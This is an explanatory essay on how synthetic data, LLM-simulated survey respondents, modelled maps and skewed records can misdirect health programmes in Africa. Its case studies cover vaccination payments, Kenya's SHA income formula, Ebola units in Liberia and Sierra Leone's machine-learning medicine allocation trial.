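In *Generative Data Modelling for Diverse Populations in Africa*, Simmons, Hagan and Schack (2025) started with data on 4,227 South Africans from a WHO survey of people aged 50 and over, conducted between 2007 and 2010. They generated 104,227 synthetic records from this data with each of three methods. They present the approach as an inexpensive way to make research and policy more representative.

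The method that scored best, CTGAN, trains two neural networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into invented records of people, each with an age, a sex, a blood pressure and so on. A discriminator learns to distinguish these from real records. Each network adjusts as the other improves, and after 300 passes through the survey the generator's records look fairly realistic. The generator can then produce any number of new records from fresh random numbers. Another method, TVAE, learns to compress real records into a few numbers and rebuild them. It creates new records by applying the same rebuilding step to random numbers.

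Before any of this, Simmons and colleagues used a similar pair of networks to fill in missing answers. The table shows what happened to the figures along the way. ("Coloured" is the South African term for a population group of mixed ancestry.)

| | Survey | After filling gaps | CTGAN | TVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black African | 53% | 55% | 52% | 73% |
| Coloured | 17% | 19% | 21% | 10% |
| Indian or Asian | 8% | 14% | 18% | 6% |
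| White | 7% | 11% | 8% | 12% |
| Race not recorded | 15% | – | – | – |
| Diagnosed with hypertension | 27% | 29% | 37% | 23% |

The trouble began when the software filled in race for the 643 people missing it. It classed 431 of them, or 67%, as Indian, Asian or white, groups that made up only 17% of the people whose race the survey did record. The 643 may really have been unusual, but the published figures don't establish that. CTGAN then raised the Indian or Asian share further, to more than twice what the survey had recorded.

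CTGAN nonetheless received a quality score of 89%. The score measures how closely the synthetic data match the data the generator learned from, in single columns and in pairs of columns. It does not measure how closely they match South Africa itself, and a generator with a perfect score would also reproduce the survey's gaps.

The extra 100,000 records could not fill those gaps, because everything the generator had learned about South Africans came from the same 4,227 people. The rest of each record came from random numbers. If the survey team never reached a remote settlement where hypertension is common, synthetic records will not reveal the high rate there, however many are generated. The records also cannot describe how people's health has changed since 2010.

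The extra records make the estimate look more precise. An analyst who mistook the CTGAN records for real people would report that 36.8% had hypertension, with a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. The survey's figure after gap-filling was 29%, with a margin of at least 1.4 points.

Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025), in *Synthetic data, synthetic trust*, warn about a more extreme case, in which researchers generate 1,000 patient records from ten Native American patients. The records would look like a decent sample of a diverse population but would reflect the experience of only ten people. They recommend collecting more real data from under-represented communities, with those communities' trust and cooperation.

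Synthetic records are more useful for tasks that don't require new information about a population. A ministry can load invented patients into a new record system to check whether it crashes or double-counts before entering real patients' details. Researchers can write their analysis using synthetic data and then ask the data owner to run it on the real data.

In Kenya, Dorcas Mwigereri and colleagues at Aga Khan University tested synthetic data as a way around privacy rules that make real data hard to share. They worked with a surveillance system near Mariakani that holds information on more than 103,000 residents. According to Fogarty International Center's *Synthetic data allows for safe sharing in low-resource settings* (2026), they compared three generators on realism, usefulness for analysis and protection of privacy, and CTGAN did best overall. In this case a large real dataset already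 exists, and the synthetic version lets more people work with similar data.

Synthetic data is safer to share than real records, but it still carries some risk. In *The Use of Synthetic Data to Train AI Models*, a United Nations University brief, Marwala, Fournier-Tombs and Stinckwich (2023) point out that a generator that fits its source data too closely can expose real people. If only one woman over 90 in a small area has epilepsy, a synthetic record with those details may describe her. The brief advises using real data where possible.

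### Language models as survey respondents

Another way to avoid fieldwork is to ask a language model how people would have answered a survey. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) distinguishes this from the synthetic records above, which start from people's actual answers. A simulated respondent can be based only on a description, such as a rural woman in her thirties, and what the model learned in training.

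Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested sixteen language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on 961 questions from seven survey programmes. They gave each model a description of the population and asked what percentage had chosen each answer. They then worked out each model's equivalent random sample, as Meng did for skewed records:

Worth in respondents = V / G

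- V measures how much people's answers to the questions vary. For a question that splits people 60 to 40, it is 0.48.
- G is the model's average squared error, added up over the answer options.

On 160 questions from Afrobarometer, which surveys public opinion across Africa, the models' estimates were as accurate as random samples of 5 to 17 people. On a question that splits people 60 to 40, a sample of 17 has a typical error of about 12 percentage points, and a sample of 5 about 22 points. Assuming that every answer was equally popular was as accurate as a sample of 3.5 people, so the weakest models barely improved on that assumption. On recent American polls, the best model was as accurate as a sample of 54 people, which has a typical error of about 7 points.

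Even the figure of 17 may make the models look more accurate than they are, because Afrobarometer publishes its results and the models may have been trained on some of them. Afrobarometer also asks mostly about politics, the economy and public services, so the figures may not apply exactly to health. But a model whose estimates of opinion are off by 12 points would probably not do much better at estimating how many children slept under a mosquito net.

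Asking several models does not solve the problem, since they tend to make the same mistakes. Across all seven programmes, the best model was as informative as 23 respondents, and all sixteen together were as informative as 25. When the best model was off by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time, so a ministry that checked one against the other would usually miss the error.

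Combining simulated answers with real ones worked better than using the real ones alone for every model and every survey programme, including Afrobarometer. In theory, a model worth 17 respondents turns a random sample of 100 into the equivalent of 117. The gain is modest, but simulated answers cost very little. Bang and colleagues still advise keeping full human samples for populations that are under-represented online and for individual high-stakes questions. Many African health surveys cover such populations and ask such questions.

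Even accurate percentages for each question would not be enough for planning. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) shows that simulated people can match real ones on each question while giving combinations of answers that no real person gave. A simulation might have the right share of unvaccinated children and the right share of families far from a clinic, but put the unvaccinated children in the wrong families. A ministry choosing between outreach teams and a publicity campaign needs to know how many of the unvaccinated children live far from a clinic.

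### The dispute over modelled estimates

Defenders of modelled estimates point out that a ministry has to divide its vaccines among all its districts this year, including those without a survey. If it has no estimates, it will use something cruder, such as population size, last year's allocation or an old census. Zheng and colleagues calculated how well one census predicts local wealth in the next, about ten years later. R² was 0.42 in Malawi and −0.71 in Mozambique, where the old figures were worse than assuming every place had the same wealth. A modelled map can be wrong about many villages and still be much better than an old census. Zheng and colleagues also argue that such maps matter more now that funding for the DHS and similar surveys is declining.

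Critics object that a complete map hides how little anyone has measured. About 20 African countries supplied no surveys to the final version of Tempov, yet the map colours them the same way as the 34 that did. Aiken and colleagues worry that policymakers will mistake satellite maps for "objective" measures because the maps look technical. Officials might also be less likely to send a survey team to a shaded district than to a blank one, because the shaded district looks finished.

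The two positions conflict less once the purpose of the estimate is clear. In 2007 Christopher Murray, the founding director of the institute that later led the stunting maps, argued in *The Lancet* that predicted statistics can help with strategic decisions when nothing better is available, but that nobody should use them to monitor progress or to judge what works. This is a good rule because of how the maps are made. If a district vaccinates every child, or its vaccination programme fails, its roofs, roads and vegetation look the same, so a model that relies on them will predict the same coverage as before.

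Wealth is a partial exception, because new buildings and roads show up in satellite images. Tempov explained 69% of the variation in ten-year wealth changes in Malawi and 46% in Mozambique when it had full census data from both years. With only 5% of the earlier census, it explained about 30% in each country. Even for wealth, tracking change depends heavily on how much people measured on the ground.

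The critics' most serious charge is that estimates weaken the case for paying for surveys. This is hard to prove, since a government that cancels a survey usually has several reasons, but the temptation exists. In Malawi, starting from an old census, Tempov needed only 144 surveyed places to match what rival models achieved with ten times as many. Zheng and colleagues present this as a way to make scarce survey money go further, but a finance ministry could read it as permission to cut the survey by 90%. The saving would be risky because surveys are also needed to check that the model works. If they stopped, the maps could keep appearing every year and their errors could grow unnoticed.

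## How skewed data misdirect health programmes

A wrong estimate does harm only when someone uses it to allocate medicines, set a fee, pay a clinic or choose where to build. That decision can then change what clinics record, which carries the error into the next year's data.

### Two districts with the same illness

Suppose two invented districts, Riverside and Hilltop, each have 1,000 malaria cases every quarter. All the patients go to a clinic, and each needs one course of medicine. Riverside's clinics keep electronic records, and 60% of its cases reach the ministry's database. Hilltop's clinics use paper, and only 30% of its cases reach the database. The ministry sees 600 cases in Riverside and 300 in Hilltop, takes these numbers as a measure of need, and sends Riverside twice as much medicine as Hilltop.

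If 900 courses of medicine are available, Riverside gets 600 and Hilltop gets 300. That treats 60% of Riverside's patients and 30% of Hilltop's, whereas an equal split would treat 45% in each district.

The ministry bases the next quarter's shipments on the number of courses each district dispensed, which looks like better evidence. Those records may be perfect, but they reflect what the ministry sent. Riverside dispensed 600 courses because it received 600, and Hilltop dispensed 300 because it received 300. The ministry therefore sends the same amounts again, and will do so every quarter. This is a feedback loop, in which a decision based on data changes which data people collect next.

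With 2,000 courses, the same rule corrects itself:

| Quarter | Sent to Riverside | Sent to Hilltop | Hilltop patients without medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,333 | 667 | 333 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 800 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,111 | 889 | 111 |
| 4 | 1,059 | 941 | 59 |

Riverside has only 1,000 patients, so it can't dispense more than 1,000 courses, and the rest expire. Hilltop uses everything it gets, so its share rises each quarter. Even so, about 760 Hilltop patients go without medicine before the split evens out, although the ministry had enough for everyone from the start.

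The outcome depends on how scarce the medicine is. With 1,500 courses or fewer, the two-to-one split never changes. With between 1,500 and 2,000, Riverside eventually gets all it needs and Hilltop bears the whole shortage. A supply of 1,800, for example, ends up divided into 1,000 and 800 instead of 900 each. The error therefore persists when medicine is scarce, and the countries with the poorest data are often short of medicines too.

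The loop can also hide an epidemic. If Hilltop's cases doubled while the national supply stayed at 900 courses, its clinics would still dispense only the 300 they had. Recorded cases would at least rise from 300 to 600, and a ministry that allocated courses by recorded cases would send each district 450.

An AI model would not necessarily help. If it learned from the dispensing records, it would forecast 600 courses for Riverside and 300 for Hilltop, and the next quarter's records would match its forecast exactly. The model would score perfectly while leaving 70% of Hilltop's patients untreated. Rwanda's payment formula for health centres, which its designers fitted to past spending, carries a similar risk.

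Recording the day each district runs out is a cheap partial remedy. Over a 90-day quarter, each district sees about 11 patients a day, so Riverside's 600 courses last 54 days and Hilltop's 300 last 27. Both dispensed about 11 courses per day in stock, which shows that their needs are the same. The calculation fails if clinics stretch their stock by turning away milder cases, or if patients stop going to a clinic they expect to be out of stock. It also misses people who never go to a clinic.

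### Payment for reported vaccinations

When money depends on a count, the people who report it have a reason to inflate it. In 2000 GAVI, an international alliance that funds vaccination in poor countries, began offering governments $20 for each additional child they reported as having received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim et al., 2008) compared the reports of 51 governments with household surveys.

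| Up to 2006 | Governments' reports | Surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Additional children vaccinated | 13.9 million | 7.4 million (range 5.7–9.2 million) |
| GAVI payments | $290 million paid | $150 million due (range $115–184 million) |

GAVI in effect paid about $39 for each additional child, nearly twice what it had intended. The inflated coverage figures probably did more harm than the overpayment. According to the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), official coverage in some countries, such as Niger and Mali, was almost 100% when surveys showed it was closer to 50%. A health ministry that believed its own figure would have had no reason to send out more vaccinators, and about half the children would have stayed unprotected.

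Lim and colleagues found that the gap between reports and surveys widened when the payments began, which is decent evidence that the payments contributed. They did not know how, but clinic staff may have recorded doses badly, or supervisors may have pressed them to meet targets. The gap had also been large during an earlier international vaccination drive, so targets may inflate counts even without payments. But eight of the 51 governments reported a smaller increase than the surveys found.

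A later estimate looks much smaller. Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, also found that African governments had overstated vaccination to donors, and the Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong* puts the resulting overestimate of coverage at 5% across 41 countries. The two results are easier to reconcile than they seem, because GAVI paid for increases, and a small error in the level of coverage can greatly exaggerate an increase. If coverage really rises from 60% to 64% and a government overstates the new level by 5%, it reports about 67%, a gain of 7 points instead of 4.

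Sandefur and Glassman distinguish governments that mislead donors from governments misled by their own front-line staff. Their example of the second is primary education. When African governments abolished school fees and instead paid schools a grant for each pupil, the gap between official and surveyed enrolment, which had been 2.4 percentage points, grew by roughly 10 points. Kenya and Rwanda were two of the worst cases. A health ministry that pays clinics for each visit or vaccination gives staff the same incentive to inflate their numbers.

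The surveys in these comparisons also contain errors. Collins (2024), in *Survey measurement of vaccine acceptance and uptake in LMICs*, compared surveys from 14 countries with official vaccination records and found that people typically reported much higher uptake than the records showed. If parents also exaggerated in the surveys that Lim and colleagues used, governments had overstated coverage by even more than those surveys indicated. Parents who forgot a dose would have had the opposite effect.

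No AI was involved in any of this, but an AI system that added up the same clinic tallies would have produced the same inflated totals. AI-assigned labels would also give staff a new target. If an insurer paid extra for each case that software classed as severe malaria, clinicians might soon learn which words in a note produced that label.

GAVI froze its payments after the study appeared, according to Development Today's *GAVI halts reward payments. Study reveals bogus vaccine reporting* (2008). Christopher Murray, who co-wrote the study, wanted funders to make independent measurement a condition of funding. That is sound advice, but it depends on someone paying for the surveys.

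### Kenya's formula for health insurance contributions

Kenya's government uses what people own as a measure of what they earn. In October 2024 it replaced its national health insurer with a new one, the Social Health Authority. Employers deduct 2.75% of salaried workers' pay, but about 83% of the workforce is informal and has no payslips. The old insurer let these workers join voluntarily for a flat 500 shillings (KSh500) a month. The new one requires them to join and charges

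Monthly contribution = 2.75% × estimated household income, with a minimum of KSh300 (about $2.30)

The estimate comes from a proxy means test, a method based on a questionnaire about things such as the household's roof, toilet, radio and schooling. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, rebuilt the formula with the Kenyan outlet Africa Uncensored and The Guardian. The insurer disclosed the formula's 43 variables only after Kenya's ombudsman ordered it to respond. It never disclosed their weights, so the reporters estimated them from the 2021 survey of 17,000 households that the insurer had used. They held back a fifth of the households to test the result.

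The system that the reporters call AI is a linear regression, like Rwanda's payment formula, so it is machine learning only in a simple sense. It predicts spending, as a stand-in for income, rather than health. But it makes the same kind of errors as more advanced models, and those errors affect who can pay for treatment.

The rebuilt formula explained 66% of the variation in household spending in towns and 46% in the countryside. It overestimated the spending of 80% of the poorest households and underestimated that of more than 60% of the richest. It placed 39% of the households in the poorest two-fifths above that group, and more than half of those in the poorest quarter too high.

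This shrinkage makes poor villages look better off on satellite maps. The formula predicts the logarithm of spending, so shrinkage acts on ratios. If predicted differences in log spending in the countryside are 46% as large as the true ones, a household that spends half as much as a typical one appears, on average, to spend about 73% as much, an overestimate of 45%. A household that spends twice as much appears to spend about 1.4 times as much.

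Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) describes a hypothetical family in rural Murang'a County that earns KSh11,000 a month. Owning a phone adds KSh2,970 to the family's estimated income and a radio adds KSh1,234, while an iron roof subtracts KSh1,710. The final estimate is KSh18,500, so the family owes about KSh509 a month instead of KSh303. A poor harvest would not change the estimate, because the family would still have its phone and radio.

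Overestimating a household's income doesn't always raise its bill. The minimum payment of KSh300 corresponds to an income of about KSh10,900, so a family that earns KSh7,000 pays the same whether the formula puts its income at KSh7,000 or KSh10,000. The formula therefore overcharges a smaller share of poor households than the share whose spending it overestimates. Lighthouse Reports' test of which income band each household was placed in is a better guide to overcharging. The formula still did badly on that test, putting 54% of low-income households in the right band and nearly half in a band that was too high.

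Just before the launch, the consultancy IDinsight warned the government that the formula was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The consultants said the 2021 survey included too few very poor households and predated several economic shocks. They proposed changes that they thought would improve predictions for low-income households by 7%. When the reporters tested these changes, the share of low-income households in the right band fell to 47%. It isn't clear whether the insurer adopted the changes.

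David Khaoya, an economist who worked on the early design, told the reporters that the government had knowingly chosen to assess the rich more accurately and overcharge more of the poor, rather than assess the poor more accurately and let more rich households pay too little. He reasoned that an undercharged rich person will never complain, while an overcharged poor person can appeal. That argument makes sense only if appeals are easy, but a family that doesn't know the weights will struggle to show that its estimate is wrong.

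The insurer defends the method as a "globally recognised best practice", according to Radio Generation's *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*. *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* (Nyambura, 2026) reports that the insurer also says the formula assesses 92% of informal households at KSh850 a month or less. This doesn't answer the criticism, because most charges can be low in shillings without the right households getting the lowest ones. The invented family in Murang'a would be among the 92% and would still pay two-thirds more than it should.

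The reporters' evidence has limits too. The insurer's real formula may include undisclosed steps. People also describe their own homes when they register, perhaps less accurately than they would to a survey team, although the insurer says it tries to take some answers from government databases. Both problems could change the size of the errors but are unlikely to remove the pattern, because the method itself produces shrinkage.

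### Attention to what is easy to count

Kenya's insurer also shows how attention follows whatever a system measures. In November 2026 President William Ruto told parliament that 33.7 million Kenyans had registered, and presented this as evidence that families were better protected from medical bills. The figure comes from a live dashboard that collects data from homes and hospitals across the country. But registering only enters a person in the system. According to allAfrica's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026), the insurer reported 30.13 million registered people and 4.78 million active contributors for the period to March 2026.

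The same report listed 4.2 million members with formal jobs and 12.6 million without. If employers were paying for nearly all the formal workers, only about 600,000 of the informal members, or one in twenty, were contributing. Nobody has shown how much of this is due to the formula. Some people may have been able to pay but unwilling, and hospitals' complaints of unpaid claims probably discouraged people from joining. But a government that tracked only registrations would think the scheme was succeeding, even though the low contributions suggest it is in trouble.

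Non-payment can also distort the insurer's data. Families that have not paid risk being turned away from hospitals or facing large bills. If they stay at home, their illnesses will be missing from the claims, as in Rwanda.

New technology can direct attention in the same way. Suppose the ministry in the earlier example installs its next electronic records in Riverside, because malaria seems worst there. The share of cases recorded rises from 60% to 70% in Riverside and stays at 30% in Hilltop. If the ministry now divides 900 courses of treatment in proportion to recorded cases, Riverside gets 630 and Hilltop gets 270. The gap has widened although nobody's health has changed. The same could happen between diseases if software that finds tuberculosis on X-rays makes tuberculosis more visible than high blood pressure, which many clinics seldom check.

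### Ebola treatment units in Liberia

Planners can also use a forecast in place of a measure of need. In the summer of 2014, Ebola was spreading rapidly in Liberia. By the end of July, treatment units were overfull, and patients they had turned away were dying in the streets. The American CDC used a spreadsheet model, with no AI, and case counts up to 28 August to estimate that Liberia would have about 23,000 reported cases by 31 October without further action or changes in behaviour. The actual number was 6,525 (Washington and Meltzer, 2015, *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*).

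Rising cases and forecasts like this one led the Liberian government and its partners to plan 27 treatment units with more than 2,000 beds. *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* (Nyenswah, Kateh and colleagues, 2016) reports that 25 were built, three never opened, and many of the others were largely empty. There were already more beds than new cases by late September, and new infections peaked in early October.

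The American military built 11 of the units, ten of which opened after 22 December. The 11 units treated 28 Ebola patients in total, and nine treated none, according to Stars and Stripes' *11 US Ebola treatment centers treated only 28 patients*, citing a New York Times investigation. The deployment cost $360 million, excluding the cost of building and running the units.

The forecast assumed that nobody would do anything more, so it was not necessarily wrong just because the cases did not appear. Liberians stopped touching one another, washed their hands in chlorine and changed how they buried the dead. Washington and Meltzer estimate that treatment units and safer care in the community together prevented about 9,100 cases between 23 September and 31 October. This estimate comes from the same CDC model, refitted to later data, so it is not independent support for the forecast. Even without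 those measures, the refitted model gives only about 15,300 cases by the end of October, well short of 23,000. Either the epidemic was already slowing by late September or the original forecast was too high.

Treatment beds can save lives if they open in time. In neighbouring Sierra Leone they prevented an estimated 57,000 cases, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Ebola treatment beds prevented 57,000 Ebola cases and 40,000 deaths*. Jeremy Konyndyk, who led USAID's response, defended the building programme by saying that nobody knew where Ebola would break out next, but "you're going to need a fire station there when it does". In September, patients had recently died outside full units, so it was much better to build too many beds than too few.

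That defence is weaker for December, when the government had better data than the August forecast but construction continued. Francis Kateh, who helped lead Liberia's response, said he had known that most of the units under construction might never receive a patient, but "the train was coming full force". A UN target of two beds for every case probably contributed. *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016* notes that the response met this target in January 2015, when cases were already falling in most areas.

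By November about half of Liberia's cases were in small clusters outside the capital, some in villages that even motorcycles couldn't reach. These places needed a team that could arrive quickly, isolate patients and trace their contacts. Once the government began sending such teams, the number of further infections in each outbreak fell from as many as 27 to no more than four. A team can go to a different village the next week, so an outdated forecast does much less harm when it is used to send teams than when it is used to plan a building that takes months to finish.

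### Why AI-driven failures would be hard to detect

AI-generated data alone did not misdirect a national health programme in any of these cases. Kenya comes closest, but its formula is simple, officials chose which errors to favour, and the survey behind it was out of date. So far, such a failure could have happened in only a few national programmes. *Governments must fund data, standards and governance before scaling AI* (Nkosi, 2026) reports that participants at a meeting during the 2026 World Health Assembly described AI projects for community health as mostly isolated pilots, held back by poor data and systems that can't exchange information.

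If a national programme failed in this way, the failure could easily go unnoticed. Empty beds in Liberia were easy to photograph, but there would be no such visible evidence of medicine that never reached Hilltop. The patients who went without it would not appear in the dispensing records. Their deaths might also be missing from a civil register, and an algorithm that assigned causes of death could attribute some of them to another disease.

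Finding the error takes an outside source of data, such as the household surveys used both by Lim and colleagues and by the reporters in Kenya. Outsiders also need to know how the algorithm works, and in Kenya, getting that information took a legal request, a complaint and an order from the ombudsman.

It would also be difficult to trace a medicine shortage to the AI. An official dividing a medicine budget may look at a model's forecast, last year's deliveries, a minister's priorities and a donor's conditions. If a district then runs short, any of these could be a cause. Researchers could isolate the model's effect by comparing similar districts that did and didn't use it, but only if the ministry didn't introduce it everywhere at once. Tapera and Mgutshini found so few empirical studies of AI and health equity in the region that the lack of documented failures is only weak evidence of safety.

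### Allocation without these data

The best argument for using skewed data is that the alternative is also unfair. Officials who ignore the data fall back on last year's budget, donors' preferences or pressure from politicians. Under Kenya's old flat fee, for example, a family that earned KSh11,000 a month and joined the scheme paid 4.5% of its income, while one that earned KSh100,000 paid 0.5%. Under the new formula, the invented family in Murang'a pays KSh509, almost exactly the old fee. Even if the formula underestimated the richer family's income at KSh70,000, that family would pay KSh1,925, nearly four times as much as before.

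The formula is unfair compared with a correct assessment of income, but it may divide the burden between rich and poor better than the system it replaced. Still, by the insurer's figures, about 55% of informal households now face a charge above KSh500, and they can no longer legally opt out. Some of them are poor families whose incomes the formula has overestimated. In July 2026, when the government planned to drop a means test for university funding, a senator urged it to restore the old health insurer as well, according to allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026). If the flat fee also returned, some of these families would pay less, but so would the rich.

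Letting people decide who counts as poor has its own problems. Lighthouse Reports cites research in which proxy means tests identified poor households better than other methods, such as selection by the community. It also cites a report in which the tests missed between 44% and 71% of poor households in four countries. *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem*, a study of how a Kenyan programme identified the people it was meant to help, describes overstretched community health workers and selection methods that varied from place to place. The programme also missed eligible people, and interviewees distrusted the formula, partly because it could not capture what local people meant by poverty.

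The reply is less convincing where it relies on the idea that an algorithm removes politics from a decision. One engineer told Africa Uncensored that, once the expected revenue became clear, the government asked whether the formula could be made to raise more. Others described pressure from senior levels to launch it despite objections inside the health ministry. Politicians can influence a formula as they influence a budget, but the result is harder for the public to challenge because it looks like a neutral calculation.

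An algorithm can also spread a mistake further than a district officer can, because a biased national formula affects every district at once. However, the reporters could run Kenya's formula on several thousand test households, and a government can correct a formula everywhere with one change to the code. Neither is possible with the decisions of district officers. Governments gain this advantage only if they publish the formula, keep an independent survey to test it against, and compare the results with what officials would have done without it. Sierra Leone's government made such a comparison possible when it began to allocate medicines with AI.

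## Allocating medicines from flawed data in Sierra Leone

Since 2010 Sierra Leone has promised free medicines to pregnant women, breastfeeding mothers and children under five. Its National Medical Supplies Agency delivers them every three months to more than 1,000 public clinics and hospitals, and most of the stock comes from donors. In 2023 the agency began using a machine-learning system trained on the clinics' patchy records to divide this stock, first in five of the country's 16 districts and then in all 16. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and compares the five districts with the rest. Four of the seven authors work for the agency or the health ministry, and the other three are from the University of Pennsylvania, so the people who built and used the system also evaluated it.

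### The spreadsheet

According to agency officials, about 42% of facilities' requests went unmet before the change. This was partly due to a lack of medicine and partly to poor distribution, which left some facilities with surplus stock that often expired. In Tonkolili District in early 2022, 10% of the facilities that had run out before were still short, while 22% of those with stock had more than they needed.

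The agency used an Excel tool to divide supplies. Facilities requested medicines based on their average use over the previous three months. Typically 70% of the stock went to clinics, 15% to district hospitals and 15% to hospitals in the Western Area, which includes the capital. The agency then split the clinics' share among districts by population, poverty and requests, and each district supplied its own clinics. Time was short, so officials often used outdated records instead of new requests. District pharmacists distrusted the results and changed many of them by hand.

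A three-month average misses seasonal changes and outbreaks. It also makes a clinic that ran out of medicine appear to need little, as Hilltop did in the earlier two-district example.

Earlier planners had even less data. According to the Global Health Supply Chain Program, only 19–40% of facilities' reports arrived at one time, so the government planned malaria supplies largely from population data and sent the same quantities to every facility of the same type. Attempts to build a better delivery system had been slow. Project Last Mile, an American-funded effort modelled on Coca-Cola's supply chain, had reached about 8% of facilities after five years.

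### Making the records usable

The only digital records detailed enough to forecast each facility's needs were the monthly consumption figures in DHIS2. For the first allocation, the model had at most 37 monthly figures for each product at each facility, and many were unusable. In an earlier version of the work, *Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains*, Chung, Rostami and colleagues (2022) found that 40% of the average facility's observations were missing or unreliable.

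The researchers threw out every record that broke a simple rule:

Closing stock = opening stock + received − dispensed + adjustments and losses

If a clinic started the month with 200 packets, received 100, dispensed 150 and reported 250 left, at least one of its numbers was wrong. The researchers also removed the highest and lowest 5% of values, and records containing only zeros, which probably meant that nobody had filled in the form.

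The team also trained the model only on months without a stockout, when consumption should equal demand. This weakens the feedback loop in which small shipments lead to more small shipments. But a clinic is more likely to have enough stock in a quiet month, so the remaining records may understate demand at clinics that often run out, which also have fewer usable months. Missing reports cause a similar problem, since poorer areas tend to have fewer staff to send them. The data are not missing at random, and deleting bad records makes the problem worse in some places.

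### The forecast

The team trained one model for medicines and another for supplies such as gloves and syringes, rather than forecasting each facility separately. Both are random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts records by details of the facility, the month and past consumption. If several well-documented rural clinics use more of a medicine in the rainy season, the model can predict the same pattern at a rural clinic with few records.

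That works only if poorly documented clinics resemble well-documented ones. As a safeguard, the team added a second forecast that doesn't depend on a clinic's own reports:

Population-based forecast = p × r × C

- p is the number of people the facility serves. The team estimated it from a population map, travel times and satellite images of vegetation, which can indicate human activity.
- r is the share who are women and children, from the 2015 census.
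- C is the average quarterly demand for the product per eligible person.

A clinic serving 5,000 people, 40% of them eligible, would need 600 sachets of oral rehydration salts if average demand were 0.3 sachets per eligible person. The team used estimates like this to invent observations, which statisticians call a catalytic prior, and mixed them into the training data. The more real records there are, the less the invented ones pull the forecast toward 600. Unlike the synthetic South African patients described earlier, the invented observations add information from outside the original dataset about where people live.

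The safeguard does not correct errors in the overall level of demand, because C comes from the DHIS2 records. And if a clinic has few records and unusually sick patients, pulling its forecast towards the population average will leave it short of medicines, much as wealth maps make the poorest villages look better off than they are.

### Extra weight on likely shortages

If a hospital has 2,000 tablets in stock and will need between 500 and 900, a more precise forecast of its demand doesn't help. The team therefore trained an ordinary model, used it to plan an allocation and identified the facilities likely to run short. They then retrained the model, giving more weight to errors at those facilities. They call this decision-aware learning.

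The 2022 paper illustrates the idea with wealthy facilities with large stocks and poor ones with little. Demand follows a different pattern in each group, so a single line drawn through all the data fits neither. Giving the wealthy facilities less weight makes the line fit the poor ones better, where the allocation matters.

### Dividing the stock

The last step takes each product in turn and chooses the shipments that minimise

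Expected unmet demand = average of Σ max(demand − stock on hand − shipment, 0)

The sum runs over all facilities, and the average is over many simulated versions of the coming quarter. The total shipped can't exceed the national stock. In the best allocation, every facility that receives a shipment has the same chance of running out, because otherwise moving a packet to a facility more likely to run out would reduce the expected shortage.

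Suppose two clinics with empty shelves each expect to need 100 courses of a medicine, but demand typically varies by 10 at one and by 30 at the other. With 160 courses to divide, the steady clinic gets 90 and the erratic one gets 70. With 240, the steady clinic gets 110 and the erratic one gets 130. The method therefore favours clinics with predictable demand when medicine is scarce. The team estimated each facility's variability from its own past records, so a clinic could lose medicine because its record-keeping made demand look erratic.

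The software gives planners a quantity for each facility in the spreadsheet format they already used, and planners can change any of these quantities. It also assigns stock that will expire soon to larger facilities, which are more likely to use it in time.

Before the trial, the team tested the system on past data that the model had not seen, assuming a tight supply.

| Alternative method | How much less demand the new system left unmet |
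|---|---|
| Same system without the extra weights | 5% |
| Division by population alone | 27% |
| Three-month average with the same optimiser | 88% |
| Existing Excel tool | 98% |

These figures imply that allocating stock by population alone would have removed about 97% of the unmet demand left by the Excel tool, and that machine learning removed only slightly more. The test used recorded consumption as a stand-in for total demand, so it is a weak guide to how much medicine patients went without.

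### The trial

The government used a randomised schedule to choose the five districts (Tonkolili, Falaba, Karene, Kono and Pujehun). It first used the old method to set aside supplies for the other 11 districts. The new system then divided the remainder among facilities in the five. Deliveries finished in July 2023, with some delays because of a presidential election.

Chung and colleagues compared 312 facilities in the five districts with 746 elsewhere, using data from the third quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2023. Their method, synthetic difference-in-differences, gives more weight to control facilities whose earlier consumption moved in parallel with the treated facilities', then compares how consumption changed in the two groups. If average consumption rose from 100 to 113 in the treated group and fell from 100 to 95 in the weighted control group, the estimated effect would be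 18, or about 19% of the control group's 95.

The actual estimate was also 19%. It was 32% at facilities that had run out of something before. District staff followed the recommendations closely, and actual shipments overlapped 89–100% with the recommended ones. The server cost $30 a month for the whole country.

The direction of the effect is better established than its size. The standard error implies a range of roughly 4% to 34% around the 19% estimate, and the percentage also depends on how one converts the result. The team measured consumption in standard deviations, so that it could average tablets and syringes together, and found a rise of 0.116. In a separate analysis of how closely districts followed the tool, a different conversion turned a rise of 0.115 into 37%.

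Both figures are far from the 98% in the historical test. If 42% of demand had gone unmet, a 19% rise in consumption would cut that share by about a quarter, to about 31%.

### How well the result holds up

Chance is a serious concern with only five treated districts. An outbreak or an energetic district pharmacist can affect every clinic in a district at once, so the 312 facilities are not 312 independent tests. The team reports no detectable differences between the two groups of districts beforehand, but with so few districts it could have detected only large ones. The background data also predated the creation of Falaba and Karene, so the team gave these two districts the same values as the two control districts they had split from.

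A comparison of facilities close to district borders is more persuasive, since neighbours share weather, roads and diseases. In this comparison, consumption rose by 21–30%, depending on the distance allowed from the border. Repeating the analysis for other possible sets of five districts would show how often a rise this large appears by chance. The study's public files, *Data from* (2026), may let outsiders run this check.

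The five districts also got whatever stock was left after the government had supplied the others. The tool did not affect that amount, but if the amount happened to be large, consumption would have risen no matter how staff divided the stock.

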